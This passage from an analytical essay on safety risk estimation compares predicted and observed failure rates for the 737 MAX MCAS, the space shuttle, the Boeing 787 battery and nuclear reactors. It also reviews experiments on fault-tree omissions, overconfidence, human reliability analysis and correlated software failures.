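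The forecast gave only weak support for waiting until July. It implied about five deaths by the end of that month, above the guideline of three in a draft the FAA wrote after the crashes. The draft also sets a stricter limit of one expected death for the initial response when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident. The forecast would have reached that limit at the end of January. The comparison suggests that the schedule left little room for error, even on the FAA's optimistic assumption about crews. It does not show that the FAA broke the rules in force in 2018, because the draft was written later.

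The FAA argued in its defence that TARAM is one tool among several and that the agency would never accept a risk of further accidents without acting at once. In its written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives, it pointed out that it had issued the directive within days, begun work on a permanent change before the analysis was finished, and followed the recommendation of its technical experts in Seattle. It grounded the fleet when more data became available after the second crash.

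Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator, also told the House hearing in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident when it made its decision. He weakened this point in later written answers by stating that, after the accident, the FAA knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. The rest of the defence fairly describes how quickly the FAA acted, but it does not explain why the agency expected 99 crews in 100 to cope.

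### Where crew estimates come from

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer (not the NASA author Jones), told The Columbian how he had once estimated such a probability for a different TARAM analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how likely pilots were to respond wrongly to a particular system failure, and their answers varied hugely. Drawing on 35 years of experience with flight controls, he chose an average figure, 1 in 100, from the range they had suggested. He said TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

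When estimates vary this much, the choice of average matters. Suppose three pilots say 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100, but the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 27, which would nearly quadruple the forecast number of crashes. Jones's figure matches the one in the 737 MAX analysis. The FAA might have customarily used 1 in 100, but two cases are too few to tell.

The National Academies found that subjective judgement of this kind was normal practice. When an analysis depended on pilots' reliability, the FAA used the opinions of its flight test pilots and created simulator data if needed. It had no documented way of producing or sharing such data. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who served on the National Academies committee, told The Columbian that the FAA's estimates "weren't plucked out of the air" but did not rest on quantitative data.

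### The National Academies review

Congress ordered the National Academies review in its 2020 law on aircraft certification. Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, had pushed for the review and called the 2018 analysis "stunningly incompetent". But FAA management declined to discuss that analysis with the committee or provide further details. The committee's 13 recommendations, published in 2022, therefore concern the method in general, and the basis for the 1 in 100 figure remains unexplained.

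The National Academies committee recommended collecting data on how pilots, cabin crews and maintenance workers perform in a wide range of circumstances, for use in human reliability analysis. In the committee's description, the analyst breaks a response into small tasks and gives each a basic probability of error, often from simulator records. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress, fatigue and training, and combines them. For MCAS, the analyst would have had to estimate how a crew performs when the control column is shaking, the instruments conflict and the trim wheel is moving. The nuclear industry has used such methods for decades, but the committee warned that many of them deal poorly with situations that change quickly, as this one did. It thought the FAA might need a method made for aviation.

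The committee also wanted the FAA to report a range with each estimate. In its example, analysts have seen one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The obvious estimate is one per 100,000 hours, but the 95% range runs from about one in 930,000 hours to one in 21,000 hours. There is a 26% chance that the true rate is at least twice the estimate.

A range would not have changed the conclusion that MCAS needed correcting, because 15.4 was so far above the guideline. The Seattle office's manual, as the committee found it, also classed any foreseeable single failure that could be catastrophic as unsafe, regardless of the calculated risk. But a range would have mattered for the timing of the correction. According to the National Academies, the office ranked the urgency of corrections using only the risk over the next 90 days and the time until the guideline for the correction period was reached. Both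 depend directly on the assumed share of crews that fail.

The committee also recommended that the FAA study whether independent experts could check important TARAM results and the decisions based on them. It found no documented process for such reviews, only one recognised TARAM expert at the agency, and no formal training in the method. An independent reviewer might well have questioned the figure of 1 in 100, because noticing that one of two crews had crashed took no special knowledge of the aircraft.

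### The inspector general and the revised handbook

In 2023, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, reviewed the agency's response to both accidents. HSToday reported that he found it broadly in line with the FAA's own process for assessing risk. This supports the FAA's claim that it followed procedure, but it also means that following the procedure could lead to this decision.

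According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the inspector general called for standard training for the FAA's engineers and an update to its risk assessment guidance, which had not changed in more than a decade. AVweb also reported that the FAA still lacked quantifiable data on human factors. The FAA agreed with all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

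The inspector general later examined two 2023 incidents in which smoke came from 737 MAX engines. He found that the FAA had followed its policy but that "further assessment is warranted". AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that the FAA accepted his recommendations but still maintained that its review board process was effective.

The draft handbook would replace the 2011 edition. It is undated, but it cites a newer version of an FAA order than the one the National Academies examined in 2022, so it was probably written after their review. It partly meets the committee's request for ranges. The FAA now recommends that analysts repeat the calculation with a high and a low value when an estimate relies on engineering judgement, especially for conditional probabilities that involve human reliability. The FAA also tells them to avoid deliberately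 cautious estimates, which could divert resources from greater risks, and unrealistically optimistic ones.

The FAA's draft is more limited than the committee's proposal. The committee wanted analysts to vary all the uncertain inputs together, drawing many random combinations from each input's likely range, because testing inputs one at a time can miss combinations that push the risk over a guideline. In its draft, the FAA says that the tests are meaningful only when they vary one or two inputs, and warns against setting every input to its worst value at once. That warning is sensible, because cautious inputs compound, as they did in NASA's Apollo estimates. The committee's random draws also avoid that problem.

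The main text of the draft contains no procedure for estimating how often crews will fail. Under the draft, analysts should use operating or test data if they can, then certification data, simulation or expert opinion, and finally "informed engineering judgment". An analyst assessing another flaw like MCAS could now be expected to try a crew failure rate of 1 in 10 as well as 1 in 100, but would still have to decide which values were plausible.

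## Predicted and observed failure rates across industries

Checking whether the estimates for the Therac-25, Challenger and the 737 MAX were typical requires records that compare predictions with later outcomes. The most useful records cover the shuttle after 1986, a battery on the Boeing 787, and nuclear reactors. Careful estimates for whole shuttles and reactors were mostly within about a factor of ten of the observed rates, far closer than the NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The estimate for the battery, which covered a single rare hazard, was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

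### Shuttle risk after Challenger

When the shuttle returned to flight in September 1988, NASA officials put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 50 per flight, according to The New York Times (2005). As the agency regained confidence, its estimates fell to 1 in 145 and 1 in 161. The NASA-funded study *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) also lists a 1998 assessment of 1 in 234. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured a wing during launch.

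The shuttle flew 110 times after Challenger, with one loss. If the risk of loss was 1 in 50 per flight, the chance of no more than one loss was 35%, and if it was 1 in 234, the chance of at least one loss was 38%. Both estimates are therefore consistent with the record, although one is nearly five times the other. The whole programme had two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

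Analysts can find mistakes in an estimate by checking what it omits. The 1995 assessment gave a median of 1 in 145 and a mean of 1 in 131, but left out meteoroids and orbital debris. NASA later allowed up to a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal impact per mission. The National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy* added this to the other risks and got about 1 in 80. By 2009, NASA's analysts ranked such impacts as the largest single danger, at 31% of the total risk.

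In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They noted that this agreed well with the two losses in 129 flights up to then. But the estimate was not a prediction of those losses. The analysts already knew about the O-rings and the foam, and they were estimating the risk of a shuttle that NASA had modified after both accidents.

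### Why the first flights were the most dangerous

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's risk model and what 30 years of flights had revealed to estimate, in hindsight, the risk at important points in the programme. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 near the end. A newspaper report posted on collectSPACE, a space history site, gave slightly higher early figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

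If the risk was 1 in 10 throughout the first 25 flights, NASA should have expected 2.5 losses. The chance of one loss or none was about 27%, so either the early crews were moderately lucky or the reconstructed estimate is somewhat too high.

A new design can be much more dangerous than its average failure rate over its whole career suggests, because engineers have not yet found and corrected its flaws. Suppose a rocket has ten unknown flaws, each of which destroys it on 1 flight in 100. The first flight has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of failure. Each time a failure or near failure exposes a flaw and engineers correct it, the risk falls by about one percentage point. Once they have corrected eight of the ten, the risk is about 1 in 50.

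Unmanned rockets fit this pattern. In the launches that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the loss rate typically halved after about 40 flights. The American Thor rocket failed on five of its first ten launches. Its successor, Delta, used proven parts and replaced the unreliable ones, and seems to have started with few of Thor's unknown flaws.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely changed over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents. Flying exposes a flaw, but the risk falls only if someone acts on it. NASA had seen the O-ring damage and accepted it. A change can also increase the risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, more debris hit the shuttle, and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

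Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how accurate a detailed risk assessment would have been in January 1986. They reduced the estimated risks from the boosters and the foam to what the estimates would have been if neither accident had occurred. In this model, the actual risk before Challenger's last flight was 1 in 10, about five times the roughly 1 in 50 that analysts would have reported. This is a plausible measure of the risk they would have missed, but both numbers come from the same model, and nobody made the lower estimate at the time.

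The model also included software, which Orr's analysis had helped persuade NASA to add. Orr reports an estimated 1 in 600 chance of a fatal software error on the first flight, falling to 1 in 4,400 by the end. One such error came to light in September 1981, when all four main computers froze while astronauts in a simulator practised an emergency landing in Spain. The software had already flown once with this flaw, which was triggered only if the computers detected a third engine failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds after the second. No software error destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, but even with a 1 in 600 risk on every flight, only 0.2 losses would have been expected.

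### The Boeing 787 battery

The 787 was expected to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Each aircraft had two batteries of the same model, one of them for starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. An overheating cell in such a battery can vent, releasing smoke and flammable liquid.

Boeing classed venting without fire as hazardous and venting with fire as catastrophic. It estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, which is right at the limit for a hazardous failure. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a cell vented in flight. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. The expected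 number of events was therefore at most

52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052.

If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the predicted one. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in under 250,000 flight hours, a rate at least 120 times the predicted one. It called the calculation "probably inappropriate".

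The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had based the rate on about 14,000 of its industrial cells, none of which had failed. The NTSB accepted that manufacturers commonly estimate failure rates this way, but found no documented comparison of how the industrial and 787 cells would be used. Industrial cells, for example, do not go through the altitude changes that an aircraft battery does. The data may have been accurate for the industrial cells but not applicable to the 787.

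The analysts also misjudged what would happen after a cell failed. They assumed that an internal short circuit would make only one cell vent, without fire. They thought only overcharging could start a fire, so Boeing concentrated on preventing overcharging. In Boston, an internal short circuit overheated one cell, and the heat spread to the other seven.

The assumption rested on a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a battery whose design was not final. The cell smoked, but its neighbours did not vent. The battery was below its maximum operating temperature and lacked the electrical grounding it would have on the aircraft. After the incidents, Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. The heat spread in the two grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one. American investigators then tested an ungrounded battery at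 its maximum temperature, and every cell overheated.

The short circuit may have been a random failure. At the factory, the NTSB saw welding debris and wrinkled windings, which could cause such a fault and which inspectors could not reliably detect. But the design of every battery let one bad cell set off the rest. As with MCAS, the analysts had to estimate how often a part would fail and how the rest of the system would respond, and in this case both estimates were wrong.

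Boeing improved the insulation between cells. It also put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, so that a burning battery should not endanger the flight. These changes did not depend on a better estimate of the failure rate.

### Why very small estimates can be so wrong

Overlooking a cause of failure distorts a low risk estimate more than a high one. Suppose analysts miss a cause that destroys one flight in 1,000. If they estimated the total risk at 1 in 100, the true figure is about 1 in 91, a difference few people would notice. An estimate of 1 in 10 million, however, would be too low by a factor of 10,000. The shuttle assessments after 1986 may have been fairly accurate partly because the shuttle's risk was so high.

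Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for risks that analysts do not yet know about or take seriously. For a new system built carefully with familiar technology, the margin would equal the calculated risk, doubling the total. For a novel system built in extreme haste, it would be up to nine times the calculated risk. These multipliers come mostly from space flight, and those for unmanned rockets are based on differences between early and late failure rates, not between written predictions and outcomes. Adding nine times the calculated risk would have raised Boeing's estimate for the battery to one event in a million flight hours, still about 40 times too low.

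### Core damage in nuclear reactors

Core damage occurs when a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. Nuclear analysts estimate its probability per reactor-year, or one reactor operating for a year. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed assessment of this kind, estimated it at 1 in 20,000 for American plants. International guidelines now call for no more than 1 in 10,000 at older plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones.

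Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) compared predicted failure rates with experience in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They counted five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is one per 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

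But one tsunami wrecked all three Fukushima reactors, so their failures may count as one accident. The table shows how much this choice matters, assuming in each case that the events are independent.

| Predicted rate per reactor-year | Expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 2% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.75 | 4% | 0.1% |
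| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.05% | Less than 1 in a million |

The Fukushima reactors clearly did not fail independently, so counting them as one accident gives a total of three, which is quite compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Five independent accidents would be strong evidence against that rate. A rate of 1 in 100,000 is implausible for past reactors whether the count is three or five. It could still be right for new plants, which have safety systems that many older ones lacked.

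Analysts also disagree about which events to count. Some would leave out Chernobyl, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, add earlier core melts at Chapelcross in Scotland, Saint-Laurent in France (twice) and Greifswald in Germany, arguing that an event can be dangerous even if no radioactive material escapes. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, Wheatley and colleagues mention a more basic objection from some nuclear experts, that every reactor is too unusual for anyone to assign it a risk. They answer that most reactors belong to one generation, with a limited number of designs and similar main dangers. Their answer seems right for a rough average, though that average does not give the risk at any particular plant.

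Because nuclear accidents are so rare, estimates of their probability can depend heavily on the choice of statistical model. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* uses a model that gives recent events extra weight, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster alone raised its estimate of the next year's risk tenfold.

Benjamin and colleagues counted three accidents, a rate four times the 1975 study's estimate, but the causes may be more informative than the number. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, which the study had not accounted for. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Only Fukushima resulted from a known type of hazard, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the 1975 estimate. One event can't confirm a rate, but the study seems to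 have underestimated the risk mainly because it omitted some causes of accidents.

Predictions of an accident's cost may have been worse. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares simulated losses with a database of 99 nuclear events. Accidents costing more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the simulations implied.

### Estimates that held up

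Near misses provide more data than meltdowns. The tsunami that struck Fukushima Daiichi also flooded the neighbouring Daini plant, but one of Daini's four outside power lines survived and the operators prevented core damage. For each such event, analysts estimate the conditional probability that it would have ended in core damage. They add these probabilities and divide the total by the number of reactor-years. Three near misses in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, would give a rate of 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

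Wheatley and colleagues applied this method to American reactors. The risk was high before the Three Mile Island accident; the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated it at about 1 in 430 per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979. It then fell by a factor of about 100, which the researchers attribute to changes made after the accident. Their more recent rates support the industry's estimates of less than 1 in 10,000.

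This is the best evidence here that such estimates can be roughly right, but it is not an independent check, because the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of risk model. Those models are also still incomplete, and 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences missing from the regulator's models.

The worldwide rate of fatal airliner accidents was below 0.4 per million flights in 2017. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour from all causes, including weather and pilots' mistakes. If aircraft systems still cause about a tenth of accidents, as regulators assumed when they set the original limits, airliners are well within the 10⁻⁷ per flight hour allowed for all systems together. Most catastrophic failures that manufacturers called extremely improbable must therefore be rare. But the overall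 accident rate can't show whether a particular failure occurs once in a billion hours or once in 10 million.

Some estimates err on the cautious side, as NASA's early Apollo calculations and the declared failure rate of the 737 MAX's sensors did.

### How accidents select the cases

Suppose engineers estimate that each of 1,000 hazards has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident during a product's life. They are right about 990 of them, but the true chance for the other ten is 1 in 10. On average, the 990 hazards will cause a total of about 0.1 accidents, and the other ten will cause one. About ten in eleven accidents will therefore involve a hazard whose estimate was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Someone who reads only accident reports will see mostly wrong estimates, even though 99% of all the estimates were right.

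The count's end date can also bias the result. Investigators usually start comparing predictions with experience just after a failure, when the observed rate is at its highest. The next table continues the count past that point, with Fukushima counted as one accident.

| | Up to the accident that drew attention | Afterwards | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle losses | 1 in 25 flights | 1 in 110 | 1 in 68 |
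| 787 battery events | 1 in 26,000 flight hours | About 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 83,000 |
| Reactor core melts | 1 in 2,000 reactor-years | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

In each row, the later rate is between about a quarter and an eighth of the earlier one. Some of the drop is expected because the earlier rates were calculated just after failures, which inflated them. The rest is a real improvement, because engineers redesigned the booster joint, the battery and many reactor systems. Each row has only one to three events, too few to separate the two effects. For the battery, both rates lead to much the same conclusion, since even the later one was about 50 times the prediction.

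A fairer test would use all the predictions, including those for hazards that never occurred, but outsiders can seldom see them. The risk assessment for the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland has more than 10,000 pages and 21,730 basic events, and the software for such models is often proprietary. Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery drew public attention because two batteries failed. The same safety assessment covered the rest of the aircraft's electrical power system, but the NTSB had little reason to compare the estimates for those parts with service records.

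## Experiments on how well people estimate failure

In an experiment, researchers can see every estimate, good or bad, and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a collection of accident reports. They have studied several of the steps that went wrong in the three cases, including whether people notice missing causes and how well analysts predict a crew's response.

### A fault tree with missing branches

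In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described an experiment they had first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a category called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each. Two smaller groups saw trees with three branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

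Students who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "other". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it | Part of the missing share they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
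| 26 students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students to what the tree left out. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. But only 16 mechanics saw the incomplete tree and 13 saw the full one, so some of the difference may be chance. Even the mechanics gave "other" only about half the share it should have had.

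In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall. This result matters more for safety because a regulator mostly needs to know the total risk.

The participants judged a fault tree that somebody else had drawn, so they were more like a hospital or regulator reading AECL's than like the AECL analysts, who left software errors out on purpose. The experiment also measured only whether the groups' answers were consistent, since nobody compared them with repair records.

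### Why people overlook the omissions

Slovic and colleagues blamed availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Alternatively, someone might think of a faulty ignition switch but count it as a battery problem because both are electrical, or might reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree had included everything important.

Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying the cover story's credibility and by separately watching people list causes and sort them into categories. Credibility accounted for none of the shortfall. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguous categories added to it.

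*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a rival explanation, based on five studies. People may start by giving each listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Cutting the car tree from seven categories to four raises the equal share from 14% to 25%, a factor of 1.75. The estimate for "other" rose by a similar factor, 1.8, in the first group of students. In the second group it rose by a factor of 2.9, so equal shares can't be the whole explanation. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

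If this explanation is right, the layout of a tree can distort an estimate even when nobody has forgotten anything. An analyst who lists five kinds of hardware failure and one of software failure would start by giving software a sixth of the total. Grouping all the hardware failures together would raise that starting share to a half.

In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several earlier experiments on this equal-shares effect, but not the car experiment. They sampled 603 people in the United States, according to the peer-review platform Peer Community In. They reported support for the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

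*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also replicated the original result with pruned trees: more knowledgeable people were again less biased but still did not adjust enough. Another experiment in the series suggests that asking people to list what is missing may not correct the bias. People who had to produce more causes gave "other" a smaller share than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer list difficult and apparently took this as a sign that other causes were rare. Further experiments suggested that this mainly affects people who know little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people rely on the causes they recall.

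*Support Theory* (1994) sets out a psychological theory that covers a wider range of such results. An event seems more probable when someone spells out the ways it could happen, and less probable when someone spells out the alternatives. A longer fault tree may therefore raise an estimate without adding any data, which could correct an underestimate or produce an overestimate.

### Too much certainty

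Slovic and colleagues also asked 66 people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. At odds of 100 to 1, 73% of the answers were right. At odds of a million to one or more, 90% were right, though fewer than one answer in a million should have been wrong. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, and did somewhat better but was still overconfident.

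Most of these people had no special knowledge of the causes of death, but a 1976 study by Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke tested experts in their own field. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, but none of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But their errors may not have been independent, because they were all predicting the same embankment and one unusual feature of the clay could have misled all of them.

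### Different teams, one system

In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, ran benchmark exercises in which separate teams analysed the same reactor systems. In the first exercise, teams estimated the chance that a French reactor's auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the main supply stops, would fail when needed. Their answers differed by more than a factor of ten. Much of the spread arose because the teams' fault trees included different failures and modelled them differently. The answers were closer when the teams used a common tree, and most of the remaining difference disappeared once they also shared failure data.

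A later Ispra exercise on human error involved 15 teams from 11 countries. Their estimates again varied widely, even between teams that used the same method.

These exercises show how much an estimate can depend on who makes it. They don't show which team was most accurate, because nobody knew the feedwater system's true failure rate. The teams' agreement after adopting a common fault tree was also weak evidence of accuracy, since every team then left out any cause missing from the tree.

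### Predicting what a crew will do

The International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study compared predictions with what crews did. HRA is the kind of method that the National Academies wanted the FAA to consider for estimating pilots' errors. Boring, Forester and colleagues write in *Lessons learned on benchmarking from the international human reliability analysis empirical study* that this comparison was the main difference from earlier benchmarks.

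*Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018) describes an experiment in which thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often reactor crews would fail at particular tasks, and which conditions would cause trouble. Fourteen crews worked through the same scenarios in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Some scenarios involved a ruptured steam generator tube, and others a loss of feedwater. The analysts did not know how the crews had performed.

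A ruptured tube normally sets off radiation alarms, which make it fairly easy to recognise. In the basic version of the scenario, 1 of 14 crews failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time. In a harder version, a steam line broke first and kept the usual alarms from sounding, and 7 of the 14 crews failed. The crews had the same training in both versions. An error rate from the basic version would have been a poor guide to the harder one, as Boeing's simulator tests without the stall warning were to the MCAS accidents.

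*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the calculated and experimental results spanned a factor of nearly 1,000. The calculations were too low for one accident scenario and too high for another, so multiplying every estimate by the same safety factor would not have fixed them.

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) concluded that no method was clearly the best. In some methods, such as ATHEANA and the French MERMOS, analysts work out how a crew could misunderstand the situation. These methods tended to give better descriptions of what went wrong, but not reliably better probabilities, because analysts had little guidance on how to turn a description into a number. The analysts' knowledge and experience also made a large difference. Most methods had only one team, so it was hard to tell whether a method was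 weak or had been applied badly. A later American study addressed this by giving several methods to more than one team.

Fourteen crews are enough to show that a prediction of 1 in 1,000 is wrong when half of them fail, but too few to confirm that an error is rare. Even if no crew fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the figure the FAA assumed for 737 MAX crews, there would be only a 13% chance of seeing even one failure. A simulator trial of this size could therefore have shown that the FAA's assumption was badly wrong, but could not have confirmed it.

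### Programs that fail together

Redundancy could protect against design flaws if separate teams wrote several versions of a program and the computer used the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Nancy Leveson, who later investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and John Knight tested whether they do.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to process radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

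The versions were fairly reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed on each of two inputs.

If three versions decided by majority vote, the group would fail whenever at least two of them did. Averaged over all possible groups of three, this happened on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version, so voting would have made failures 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one input in a million. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

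This can happen even if the programmers did not copy one another or make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs written entirely separately fail together once in 10,000 inputs, whereas multiplying their failure rates would predict once in a million.

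Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of this approach to software, and his colleagues argued that the experiment used a small problem, inexperienced programmers, and a development process without the controls that a serious project would use. Better development might well have removed some of the shared failures.

Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that critics had misrepresented their conclusions. They said they had tested whether failures were independent and had not claimed that writing several versions was useless. They also pointed to coincident failures in their critics' own experiments. They had the stronger case on independence, because an assumption that fails for these programs cannot be taken for granted in others. In 1991 Dave Eckhardt and colleagues studied 20 programs written at four universities for an aircraft sensor system, and also found more coincident failures than independence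 would predict. It is much less certain how large the effect would be among professional teams that use different languages and methods.

### Estimates under schedule pressure

Most of these participants had less at stake than an engineer whose estimate could delay a product. The students had no launch date to meet, and the HRA teams did not have to redesign a reactor if their estimates were high. But engineers usually have advantages that the students lacked, such as more time, test data and colleagues who check their work. Error rates on real projects could therefore be higher or lower than in the laboratory.

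*Prejudices about Bias* (Fischhoff, 1985) discusses broader objections to such research, including flawed methods and disputes over what counts as a correct answer. The second objection applies less to the embankment and simulator studies because participants' predictions could be compared with an actual outcome.

In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996), Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in computer dependability, considered what the psychological evidence meant for engineers. He set aside errors due to fatigue and dishonesty, and acknowledged that his sources leaned towards a pessimistic view of human judgement. He expected experienced engineers to be fairly good at spotting familiar kinds of flaw, but had much less confidence in their intuition about the probability of rare events, because people develop good intuition by seeing many similar cases and learning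 how they turned out.

A car mechanic gets that kind of feedback every week, but an engineer who judges that a program will fail less than once in a billion hours cannot have watched enough similar programs to know. Strigini therefore thought it more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that a system will miss such a target than one who predicts success, because the first has probably seen projects fail.

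The experiments show that people can overlook causes and be far too certain without any pressure from a manager or client, so removing the pressure at NASA or Boeing would not have removed these errors. None of these studies tested how much pressure adds to the errors, for example by giving some engineers a tight deadline or telling them which answer the client preferred. A deadline could plausibly make omissions worse, because searching for further causes takes time. A client's preferred answer can distort the result even when the analyst's judgement is good, as NASA's own figure for booster failure did in the studies it commissioned.

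## Whether an unknown design flaw can be given a probability

Strigini distrusted engineers' intuition about very rare failures because nobody sees enough of them to learn from. Testing is limited for the same reason. A long test without failures can support a claim of one failure in some thousands of hours, or perhaps some hundreds of thousands if many copies are tested, but nowhere near the billion hours that aviation regulators have in mind for catastrophic failures. Anyone who wants to claim a lower failure rate than testing can support needs other evidence, and specialists have argued for decades about whether any other evidence is good enough.

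### What a clean test record can support

A design flaw has a failure rate only in the sense that its triggering inputs occur partly by chance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, models software failure this way. If each input has a probability p of triggering a flaw and the program handles K inputs an hour, the program fails at an average rate of λ = Kp per hour, but that rate is difficult to determine.

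With a constant rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is

P(no failure in t hours) = exp(−λt).

Suppose a manufacturer claims that the rate is no higher than some limit L. If the true rate were above L, the chance of a clean test would be less than exp(−Lt). To make the claim with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

exp(−Lt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / L ≈ 3 / L.

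The same reasoning works for separate trials, such as flights or treatments. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claimed limit per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Time for one copy to run the 99% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6 months |
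| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 5,300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

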